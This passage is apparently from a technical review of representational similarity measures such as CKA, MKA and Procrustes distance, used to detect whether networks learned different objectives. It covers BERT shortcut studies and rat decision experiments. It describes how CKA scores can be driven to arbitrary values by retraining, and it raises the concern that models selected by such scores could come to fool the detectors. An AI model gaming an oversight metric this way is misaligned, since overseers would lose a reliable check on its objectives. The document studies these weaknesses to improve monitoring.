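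In the experiment, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though each cloud kept its shape and the two stayed separate throughout. By calculation, CKA should reach 0.2 at a distance of about 11, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cloud. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby inputs more weight than distant ones, also fell, except when the kernel was very narrow, a setting that is much less informative in other tests.

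### A single outlier

If S contains just one input, with activations x̂, then ρ = 1/n and m = x̂. Moving all the other inputs one way is the same as moving this one the other way, because centring removes any shift that all inputs share. The limit becomes

‖x̂‖²√D / ((n − 1)E‖x‖²).

For 10,000 inputs, with x̂ of typical length and D equal to 100, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep the same positions relative to one another.

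With these numbers, CKA is still about 0.7 when the outlier has moved 32 times the typical length of an activation vector, and it falls to 0.1 at about 100 times. A layer with outliers this far away would be unusual, but closer outliers can also distort the score.

### Why a later layer can ignore the shift

Each unit in the next layer computes w·x + b, where x is the current layer's activations, w is the unit's incoming weights and b is its bias. Adding c times a vector v to x changes this to w·x + c(w·v) + b. If v is orthogonal to the incoming weights of every unit, the middle term is zero, and the next layer's activations stay the same however large c is. Such directions always exist when a layer feeds into a smaller one. If 512 units feed into 10 outputs, the directions that have no effect on the outputs fill a space of at least 502 dimensions.

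Two coin-seeking agents with the same policy could have a low CKA score if one of them had an extra unit that took large enough values in levels with a dark background. If the unit had no outgoing weights, it would not affect the agent's actions, but a detector that relied on the score would raise a false alarm.

If the next layer does have weights along v, the same shift could completely change what the agent does in dark levels. CKA would be equally low in both cases.

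### Manipulating trained classifiers

Davari and colleagues next applied such shifts to a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. Then they moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also greatly reduced CKA, but only at much larger distances.

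In a further experiment, the researchers retrained the network itself, instead of editing its recorded activations, to produce CKA scores of their choice. A CKA map is a grid of the scores between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers have used such maps to draw conclusions about how networks of different widths, depths and designs work. The training loss had one term for matching the network's original outputs and another for matching a target CKA map. The algorithm reduced the weight of the second term whenever accuracy on validation images fell too far. The table gives the resulting accuracies on test images.

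| Target for the CKA map | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, Gaussian-kernel CKA | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| High similarity between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

They also altered the convolutional network so that its CKA maps looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and its accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They then altered wide networks so that their CKA maps no longer showed the large blocks of similar layers that earlier studies had treated as characteristic of such networks. For a ResNet-34 five times the normal width, this reduced accuracy only from 93.7% to 93.2%.

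The networks in the first column of the table also kept their accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The original averaged 66.0% on these, and the manipulated versions averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of one manipulated network and found that training had produced a subset translation by itself, moving a group of images from one class far away from the rest.

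All versions of a network therefore performed the same task with closely matched accuracy. Their outputs may still have differed, since two networks can both be right 85% of the time and make different mistakes. The maps also compare layers within one network, so the experiment does not directly measure how CKA between two separately trained networks would change. Because the researchers set out to change the scores, their success rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would cause a false alarm.

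The results show that training can optimise CKA almost independently of performance. If a developer rewarded a model for a high CKA with a trusted model, or selected models by this score, the score could rise without any change in the learned objective. Shah and colleagues worry that selecting models with interpretability tools might produce models that deceive those tools. That concern applies here too, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

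### High scores from the inputs themselves

CKA can also be high for networks that do very different things. Davari and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left a third untrained. In the early layers, the first network had a relatively high CKA with both of the others, whether or not they started from the same random weights. Yet the networks' filters looked drastically different, and linear classifiers trained on their early activations differed in accuracy.

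Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, so two networks can inherit the same pattern of similarities from the images. In one comparison of first layers, CKA was 0.99 between two networks with heavily randomised weights, but only 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet (a large set of photographs) and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

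To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute the matrix K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs. They subtract from each network's similarity matrix K the multiple of K⁰ that best fits it, then calculate CKA from the remainder. The corrected scores were 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, which is the expected order. The comparison used only 20 images, and small samples also inflate CKA, so small-sample bias may have contributed to the original scores.

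A larger test supports the correction in early layers but not in late ones. Cui and colleagues checked how often CKA between an ImageNet classifier and each of 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers was significantly higher than between randomised networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA was significantly higher for 0% to 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers randomised the weights, while corrected CKA was significantly higher for all of them. From the fifth block onwards, neither version was significantly higher for more than 4% of pairs. This limits the corrected version's use for detecting objectives, which may well depend on features that only later layers compute.

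The correction seems more promising for measuring how much fine-tuning changes a model. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. One would expect the model to drift further from its original state the less the new language resembles English. The rank correlation between the language's similarity to English and the model's similarity to its original state was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. But the correction barely helped predict how classifiers would differ on unfamiliar inputs. Differences in CKA on ordinary images had an average rank correlation of 0.139 with differences in accuracy on corrupted images, and the correction raised this only to 0.145.

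### Which inputs to compare

Even without such inherited similarity, CKA depends on the inputs a researcher chooses. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. ("Objective" in the title means the training loss, not a learned objective.) Pairs of models with a very high or very low average CKA had fairly stable scores across datasets, but the scores of pairs in the middle range varied considerably. The relative similarity of different pairs also sometimes changed between datasets. It was most consistent for self-supervised models, which are trained without human labels, and less consistent for image classifiers and models trained on captioned images.

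The link between CKA and behaviour also depended on the images. When the images all came from a single domain, differences in CKA correlated strongly with differences in task performance. The correlation varied widely for image sets that covered many domains and was consistently low for specialised sets such as medical images. A developer who validates a CKA threshold on one set of inputs therefore cannot assume that it works on another.

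The coin-seeker and the exit-seeker are an extreme example, with a CKA of 1 on ordinary inputs and as low as 0 on inputs that separate their objectives. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a CKA score from a finite set of inputs establishes similarity only on those inputs, unless the set is rich enough to determine the representations elsewhere. Adding inputs of the same kind does not help if none of them separates the objectives.

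### Too few inputs for the number of units

More inputs do help with estimator bias. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the linear CKA of two unrelated random matrices. If both have N inputs and P units, it simplifies to

P/(P + N + 1).

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated layers with 512 units | CKA of unrelated layers with 4,096 units |
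|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The bias arises because the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the dot product of each input's activation vector with itself. These entries are large and positive in both networks, whatever the networks have learned. Units in real layers are correlated, so the participation ratio D roughly replaces P, and the inflation is usually smaller than in the table.

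CKA can still mislead. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same images, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. For brain scans (fMRI), ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) the two scores were equal. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries, gave scores of about zero for all shuffled data. For correctly ordered data, it gave small positive scores for fMRI but no positive scores for MEG.

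*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's representations raised their ordinary CKA with a reference representation. An agent could therefore look more similar to a trusted model than another agent does just because its activations are noisier.

Researchers often report the best match among many pairs of layers, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that this maximum rises with the number of pairs even when the networks are unrelated. The paper's permutation test corrects for this if the researcher applies each shuffle to all layers and recomputes the maximum each time. The test also assumes that inputs are exchangeable, but successive frames seen by a game-playing agent resemble each other, so the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves this dependence, for example by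 moving whole episodes.

### How common these failures are

Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA. They write that many applications may never involve the problematic transformations, but they recommend particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models.

Large shifts that don't affect the output may be rare in ordinary training. The minimum representation-norm solutions that Braun and colleagues studied exclude strongly active units that have no effect on the output, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also discourages them. Kornblith and colleagues successfully matched layers across random seeds, which would be hard to explain if large shifts were arbitrary and widespread.

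However, milder versions do occur. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that a few dominant images caused the high similarity between late layers in large classifiers, as Davari and colleagues point out. A baseline from models that differ only in random seed offers some protection because it includes shifts that arise by chance. But if these shifts vary a lot between seeds, the baseline becomes so wide that a difference in objectives may go undetected. The baseline doesn't protect against a model that someone trained to have a particular CKA score.

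### Repairs

Debiasing is the easiest repair to justify because it costs little and removes most of the inflation from small samples. It cannot remove all of it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, nor one of the squared Procrustes distance. They study a related distance, which leaves out the normalisation in CKA. If ⟨K, H⟩ denotes the average product of corresponding entries in two centred similarity matrices, the squared distance is

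⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨H, H⟩ − 2⟨K, H⟩.

This quantity has an unbiased estimator. Xiong and colleagues' bound on its variance depends on 1/M + 1/N for M inputs and N sampled units, and the rate does not worsen as the inputs become more complex. They therefore advise sampling inputs and units in similar numbers. This advice matters most in neuroscience, where researchers can record only some neurons. In an artificial network they can usually record the whole layer, so the main concerns are which inputs to use and how many.

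The new distance doesn't solve the problem of translated subsets. Without normalisation, it grows without limit as the subset moves away, and it also depends on the overall scale of the activations. When two representations are nearly identical, the usual resampling estimate of its uncertainty becomes unreliable, and researchers need a different test. Xiong and colleagues do not present the distance as generally better than CKA, and they recommend using several measures.

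*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) addresses translated subsets with a measure called manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA). For each input, MKA gives larger weights to closer neighbours and a weight of zero to all inputs outside its nearest neighbours. The weights add up to the same total for every input. MKA compares these weights between the two networks much as CKA compares dot products. Moving a whole cloud of points leaves most inputs with the same neighbours. In a test based on Davari and colleagues' two clouds, MKA settled at a high value as the distance between them grew, while CKA fell.

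Islam and colleagues got mixed results on trained networks using the ReSi benchmark, which includes the test with planted shortcut features. MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but CKA was clearly better for language models. Local measures, including MKA, did about equally well on networks that process graphs. Klabunde and colleagues had also found no measure that was best in every domain.

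MKA avoids some false alarms, but it may also miss real changes. For example, an agent's activations in dark levels could shift in a direction that the next layer uses, making the agent turn around in those levels. The neighbours within the dark levels and within the bright levels could stay the same, so MKA would remain high despite a large change in behaviour.

CKA now has so many corrected versions that the name no longer refers to a single measure. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five software packages. The versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another. A threshold such as 0.9 is therefore meaningful only for a particular kernel, estimator and way of reporting the score.

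### What a low or high score supports

A debiased CKA well below the seed baseline is good evidence that two networks arrange the chosen inputs differently on a large scale, but weak evidence that they learned different objectives, because the difference may come from outliers or lie along a direction that does not affect the output. A researcher can check for outliers by removing the few inputs with the longest activation vectors and recalculating CKA. If CKA remains low but MKA is high, whole groups of inputs may have moved, and the next step is to test whether that movement affects the policy's output.

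A high debiased CKA score, after correcting for similarity between the raw inputs, is evidence that two representations arrange those inputs similarly along their largest directions of variation. The representations could still differ along a direction with little variance, or on other inputs.

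## BERT models that agree on the test set and disagree beyond it

Davari and colleagues altered their image classifiers on purpose, but ordinary training can also produce models that follow different rules but get nearly equal test scores. The best-studied example is a public set of 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Transformer language model. Several research groups have tried to use the copies' activations or weights to identify which ones rely on a shortcut.

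### One hundred fine-tuning runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

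One shortcut for this task is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The HANS test set, which McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick, contains pairs for which this assumption is right and pairs for which it is wrong. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts, which are to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words (the subsequence shortcut) or any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause (the constituent shortcut). "Contradicts" and "neither" count as one answer in HANS, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

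| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, not used in training | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence shortcut wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent shortcut wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The spread was even wider on pairs that only swap the subject and object, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. HANS therefore contains inputs that separate two rules that MNLI scores hardly distinguish. But no model had fully learned the intended rule. Even the best one was barely above chance when word overlap was misleading, so all the models relied on the shortcut to some degree.

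The models also behaved slightly differently on MNLI. On average, two models agreed on the label for 93.1% of the 9,815 examples and disagreed on nearly 680. A comparison of activations on MNLI could pick up the causes of those disagreements, so these models are a less demanding test than the two that Shah and colleagues imagine, which behave identically in training.

### Scoring a measure by what it predicts

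Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used these models to test how well similarity measures track differences in behaviour. They choose a functional score f, such as accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, and take the model with the highest f as the reference A. For every other model B, they calculate |f(A) − f(B)| and use the similarity measure to calculate the distance between the two models' activations in a given layer. They judge the measure by the rank correlation between these two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the further a model's activations are from A's, the further its HANS accuracy falls below A's.

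The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over layers. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the activations. Ding and colleagues could not compute it for the image classifiers because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

| Models | Functional score | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs | HANS, word overlap wrong | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
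| 100 smaller BERTs (10 pretraining seeds, 10 fine-tuning seeds each) | Test with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The same smaller BERTs | Test with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.06 | – | 0.06 |

The first row is encouraging because the distances partly predicted accuracy on HANS, even though the researchers recorded activations only on MNLI sentences. Ding and colleagues report that CKA's correlation depended heavily on the layer, rising from 0.36 in the first to 0.66 in the seventh, then falling to 0.19 in the twelfth and last. PWCCA's correlation was still 0.57 in the last layer. From the ninth layer on, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes distance, which was significantly better than CKA.

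These correlations are too weak to classify individual models reliably, and a developer would not know in advance which layer to use. The procedure also uses HANS to choose the reference model, so anyone who can follow it already has inputs that separate the models. Choosing a reference at random would probably work less well. Ding and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model may be more similar to accurate models than to other inaccurate ones, which make different mistakes.

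The other rows are much less encouraging. For the test with numbers, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together. Some of the differences from pretraining may be irrelevant to behaviour, since *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are almost identical.

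### Deleting principal components

CKA may have done worse on HANS because it gives little weight to low-variance directions. To test this, Ding and colleagues split the activations of a layer in a pretrained BERT into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and deleted them one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured the distance from the original activations and trained a probe to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They counted the change as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between BERTs pretrained from different random seeds.

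| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

These figures are for the last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and chance was 50%. The layer has 768 neurons, so only about 23 components were left when CKA fell below the seed baseline. A detector that relied on CKA would have missed the probe losing more than half of its advantage over chance.

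The formulas for the two measures explain the difference. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th component and K the set of components that remain. CKA between the original and the reduced activations is then

√(Σ_K λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²),

while the squared Procrustes distance, with both matrices rescaled to norm 1, is

2 − 2√(Σ_K λᵢ / Σ λᵢ).

CKA squares the variances, so small components have almost no effect on it. Suppose a layer has 100 components and component i has variance λᵢ = 1/i. Deleting the smallest 90 removes 44% of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.97. The squared Procrustes distance between them is 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 2.

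PWCCA is sensitive, but it also responds strongly to chance. When Ding and colleagues compared BERTs pretrained from different seeds, the PWCCA distance between two networks' seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer from the fourth or the tenth despite the change of seed. Procrustes distance was in between, needing a gap of four or five layers to tell them apart.

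The deletion test is artificial because fine-tuning does not remove components in order of size, and a sentiment probe does not show which information a policy uses. But the test confirms on a real language model that a similarity score can stay within the seed baseline while useful information is lost.

### Which layers differ

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) looks for the layers where the BERTs diverge. It takes the ten models out of 100 that scored best on the HANS pairs with misleading word overlap and the ten that scored worst, and joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another without a trained stitching layer. This works because all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

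Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two models from the same group still barely reduced it. CKA on MNLI sentences also distinguished the groups only in the later layers.

This seems to conflict with the low correlation that Ding and colleagues found for CKA in the last layer, but Brown and colleagues compared only the extremes, while Ding and colleagues ranked all 100 models. A measure can separate the extremes and still rank the models between them badly. Brown and colleagues also used HANS to form the groups and did not try to find them automatically, so their result shows that the groups differ on ordinary inputs, but not that a developer without HANS would have noticed the difference.

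### Comparing weights instead of activations

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did find groups among the 100 models without using HANS. Their method compares weights. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they evaluated mixtures αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ at ten equal steps from one model to the other, using 512 MNLI validation examples. If L is the loss on these examples, the height of the barrier between the models is the maximum over α of

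L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)).

A high barrier between two models means that mixtures of them perform much worse than the models themselves. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any part of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the models into groups of 88 and 12.

On examples where word overlap was misleading, accuracy averaged 30.1% in the larger group of 88 models and 9.6% in the smaller group of 12. No model in the smaller group exceeded 16%, so flagging that group as models scoring 16% or less would have produced no false positives. It would probably have missed some low-scoring models in the larger group, though. Accuracy there had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so if it was roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of those models also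 scored below 16%.

The larger group also had a higher average accuracy on MNLI, 84.4% against 83.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points in each group. Juneja and colleagues argue that this does not mean the smaller group was simply slightly worse at the task. They note that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that models which resisted the constituent shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI and to fall in the smaller group. A model has to recognise grammatical structure to apply that shortcut. On their reading, the larger group had learned a shortcut based on syntax and the smaller group one based on unordered words, so neither had learned the intended rule.

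Results on other tasks and models limit what one can infer from such clusters. Among 48 BERTs fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, large barriers separated one model from the rest, and a developer who discarded this outlier would have lost the model that generalised best to unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters.

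The method also takes a lot of compute. Comparing all pairs of the 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, and the Euclidean distance between weights predicted HANS accuracy about as well. Both methods require models with the same architecture, and they make most sense when the models start from the same pretrained weights. Earlier researchers had found barriers between image classifiers trained from scratch, even with the same initial weights, so a barrier alone is not evidence that two models learned different rules. Activation measures can compare networks with different architectures, but for fine-tuned copies of one model there is little reason to look only at activations.

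### Differences that arise in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues' models all had the same pretraining. Yang and Park (2026) varied the pretraining seed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as arbitrary codes, so the models had to infer where the cities were. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test combined cities from both regions.

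The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and after fine-tuning the median accuracy on unseen examples of the familiar kind was 0.89, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A linear probe of the models before fine-tuning partly predicted which would do better on the mixed examples. The top tenth of models by probe score included 7 of the 15 that later reached at least 0.30, but about three quarters of the models in that top tenth stayed below 0.30.

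Yang and Park then showed that the representations caused the difference. They trained two poor models to match a good model's fifth-layer activations on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to match the good model's output probabilities instead left their accuracy at 0.07, although their outputs became more similar to the good model's. Transferring activations also improved generalisation in two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, but only when the activations came from deep layers.

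This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that activations can contain information about future behaviour that outputs on familiar data do not reveal. However, the evidence concerns what a model will learn from later fine-tuning. A model that fails on the mixed examples may also lack a common map of the two regions, which would be a missing capability rather than a different objective.

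### The ReSi benchmark

The results on BERT cover only a few measures and one family of language models. The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues has six tests and applies its 24 measures to 14 architectures on seven datasets. The architectures include image classifiers, networks that process graphs, and three language models: BERT, its variant ALBERT, and the more recent SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters.

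| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to models whose accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Give lower similarity to models whose individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomisation | Distinguish models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones |
| Shortcut affinity | Distinguish models that rely on a planted shortcut to different degrees |
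| Augmentation | Distinguish models whose training data contained different amounts of noise or other alterations |
| Layer monotonicity | Rate nearby layers of a network as more similar than distant ones |

No measure ranks first in every domain. CKA ranks first overall for language models, but eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, does best on images. PWCCA, the best of the three measures on HANS, is in the bottom half for language models. Even among language models, a high overall rank does not guarantee success on a given test. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was only 0.18 for BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI.

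The shortcut test is the closest to the problem of the 100 BERTs, but it is easier in one respect, because the models behave differently on the inputs it uses. With three groups of five models, a measure that assigned similarities at random would score about 0.29 out of 1.

| Language model and dataset | CKA | Procrustes | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
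| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The high scores for SmolLM2 suggest that the poor results for BERT do not apply to language models in general. Factors other than size may explain the difference. The SmolLM2 models all started from one pretrained model, whereas the BERTs came from pretraining runs with different seeds, which adds irrelevant variation. But the ALBERT models also had a common starting point, and their scores were mixed. The shortcuts also differed. SmolLM2's prompt contained the answer itself, while BERT and ALBERT had to learn the meaning of new symbols.

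ReSi may also underestimate what the measures can do, because all tests except layer monotonicity use only the final hidden layer, where CKA did worst on HANS. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that this layer was chosen because it feeds directly into the classifier, so its activations are closely tied to the model's predictions.

### Is a learned shortcut a learned objective?

Reliance on word overlap resembles a proxy goal. It gives the right answer often enough in training that the training loss hardly penalises it, and it shows only on inputs where the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. The models that relied on it most also applied it consistently to unfamiliar sentences. They were right on more than 90% of the HANS pairs where the shortcut works and wrong on about 90% of those where it fails, whereas a model that was merely confused would have scored about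 50% on both.

The competence that the definition of a learned objective requires is nevertheless harder to establish for a classifier. If a maze agent heads for the exit from new starting points and finds another route when its path is blocked, that is evidence that it pursues the exit. A classifier makes only one decision per input, and any rule it follows maximises some reward function, namely one that rewards exactly the labels it gives. Langosco and colleagues' distinction between pursuing another goal and having no goal is therefore hard to apply to classifiers.

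It is also difficult to tell whether a model has learned a different rule or lacks an ability. On HANS pairs with passive sentences, such as the one about the doctor and the actor, none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models got more than 4% right. The models may all have ignored the grammar of the passive, or they may have been unable to use it in this task. Brown and colleagues found that the early layers are interchangeable, which might suggest that models that rely on word overlap have the same grammatical information as the others but do not use it. However, they measured accuracy on MNLI, where a model can do well with little grammar. A better test would be to probe both groups for subject and object on HANS sentences, then alter that information in the activations and see whether the answers change.

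The BERT results are therefore best read as evidence about detecting different learned rules. Detecting different objectives could be easier if an objective affects many decisions and so has a larger effect on the activations. It could be harder if the agents, like the models Shah and colleagues imagine, have the same knowledge and differ only in how they use it.

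## Rats that make similar decisions through different neural computations

McCoy and colleagues' BERT models followed different rules, which showed in their answers on HANS. By contrast, animals trained on a single task for the same reward can make similar decisions, though their brains may compute those decisions in different ways. A detector that treated every internal difference as a difference in objective would then wrongly report that the animals had different objectives.

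### One task with two contexts

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on a listening task. In each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short tones at an average rate of 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either high or low. A cue before the tones indicated which feature mattered. In the location context, the rat earned water by turning towards the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The same tones could therefore require opposite turns depending on the context, and the rat had to add up evidence about the relevant feature while ignoring the other.

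Most rats learned the task in two to five months, and the researchers collected more than 120,000 trials from each of 20 rats. All of them performed well, relying mostly on the relevant feature in each context. The rats shared a task and a reward, so the study shows that they used different computations but not that they had different goals.

Pagan and colleagues also recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. While a rat listened, the part of the activity that predicted its choice moved along a nearly straight line, which they call the choice axis. This axis pointed in almost the same direction in both contexts. Evidence about the irrelevant feature still reached the frontal cortex, so the rats did not simply block it at an earlier stage.

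### Three ways to ignore irrelevant evidence

Pagan and colleagues assume that the position of the network's activity on the choice axis represents the evidence so far, and that the activity can stay at any position on the axis between tones. The axis is then a line of stable states, called a line attractor. Each tone pushes the activity by an input vector i, which may point partly or wholly away from the axis. The activity then settles back onto the axis, with a net movement along it of s·i. The selection vector s depends on the network's internal connections and determines how far a push in any direction moves the activity along the axis.

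To solve the task, a network needs s·i to be larger when a feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Let Δ stand for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average. The required difference then has three parts:

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī.

Here Δi∥ is the change in the input parallel to the choice axis and Δi⊥ is the change perpendicular to it. The three terms are called direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation. Any network that solves the task under these assumptions uses one or more of them.

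The table gives an invented two-dimensional example in which the first dimension is the choice axis. Each cell lists the relevant context first and the irrelevant context second.

| Mechanism | Input vector | Selection vector | Difference between contexts at once | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0); (0, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1); (0, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
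| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1); (0, 1) | (1, 1); (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

All three networks reach the same end point, but they differ in how quickly context takes effect. Under direct input modulation, a relevant tone immediately moves the activity along the choice axis. Under the other two mechanisms, the tone first pushes the activity off the axis, and the effects of the contexts diverge only as the activity settles.

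A rat with a slow mechanism should therefore be worse at telling relevant from irrelevant evidence near the end of a trial than earlier in it, while a rat with a fast mechanism should do equally well throughout. For example, if settling follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, a tone 1.3 seconds before the decision has 99% of its full context-dependent effect, but a tone 0.1 seconds before it has only 28%.

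### How individual rats differed

Pagan and colleagues first tried the analysis on artificial recurrent networks, in which the activations at each time step feed into the next. They trained 1,000 networks on the task and found that most relied mainly on selection vector modulation. They also worked out how to build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms. All of these performed the task, and their average trajectories looked much like those of the rats. Therefore, comparing average trajectories, as earlier studies had done, could not reveal which mechanism a brain was using.

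The response to single tones was more informative. For each of the seven rats and each feature, the researchers estimated how the effect of a tone on the choice axis differed between contexts, and how this difference grew over time. Some estimates showed an immediate difference and others a gradual one. The same rat could show an immediate difference for one feature and a gradual one for the other, with no apparent correlation between the two features.

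The rats' choices supported this finding. The researchers used the first half of the tones to estimate the speed of the neural effect, and the second half to estimate how a tone's influence on the choice depended on when it played. As the theory predicts, the two estimates were strongly correlated (r = −0.73 across 14 combinations of rat and feature). This correlation makes it unlikely that the neural differences were just noise, which was a concern because the number of recorded neurons per rat ranged from 54 to 2,047.

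The data show only where each rat falls on the scale from fast to slow. They cannot distinguish selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation, so two equally slow rats may use different mechanisms.

The rats thus performed similarly overall, but their behaviour differed in detail. With enough trials, an observer who knew what to look for could have found the difference from their choices alone. Differences in behaviour therefore need not come from different goals.

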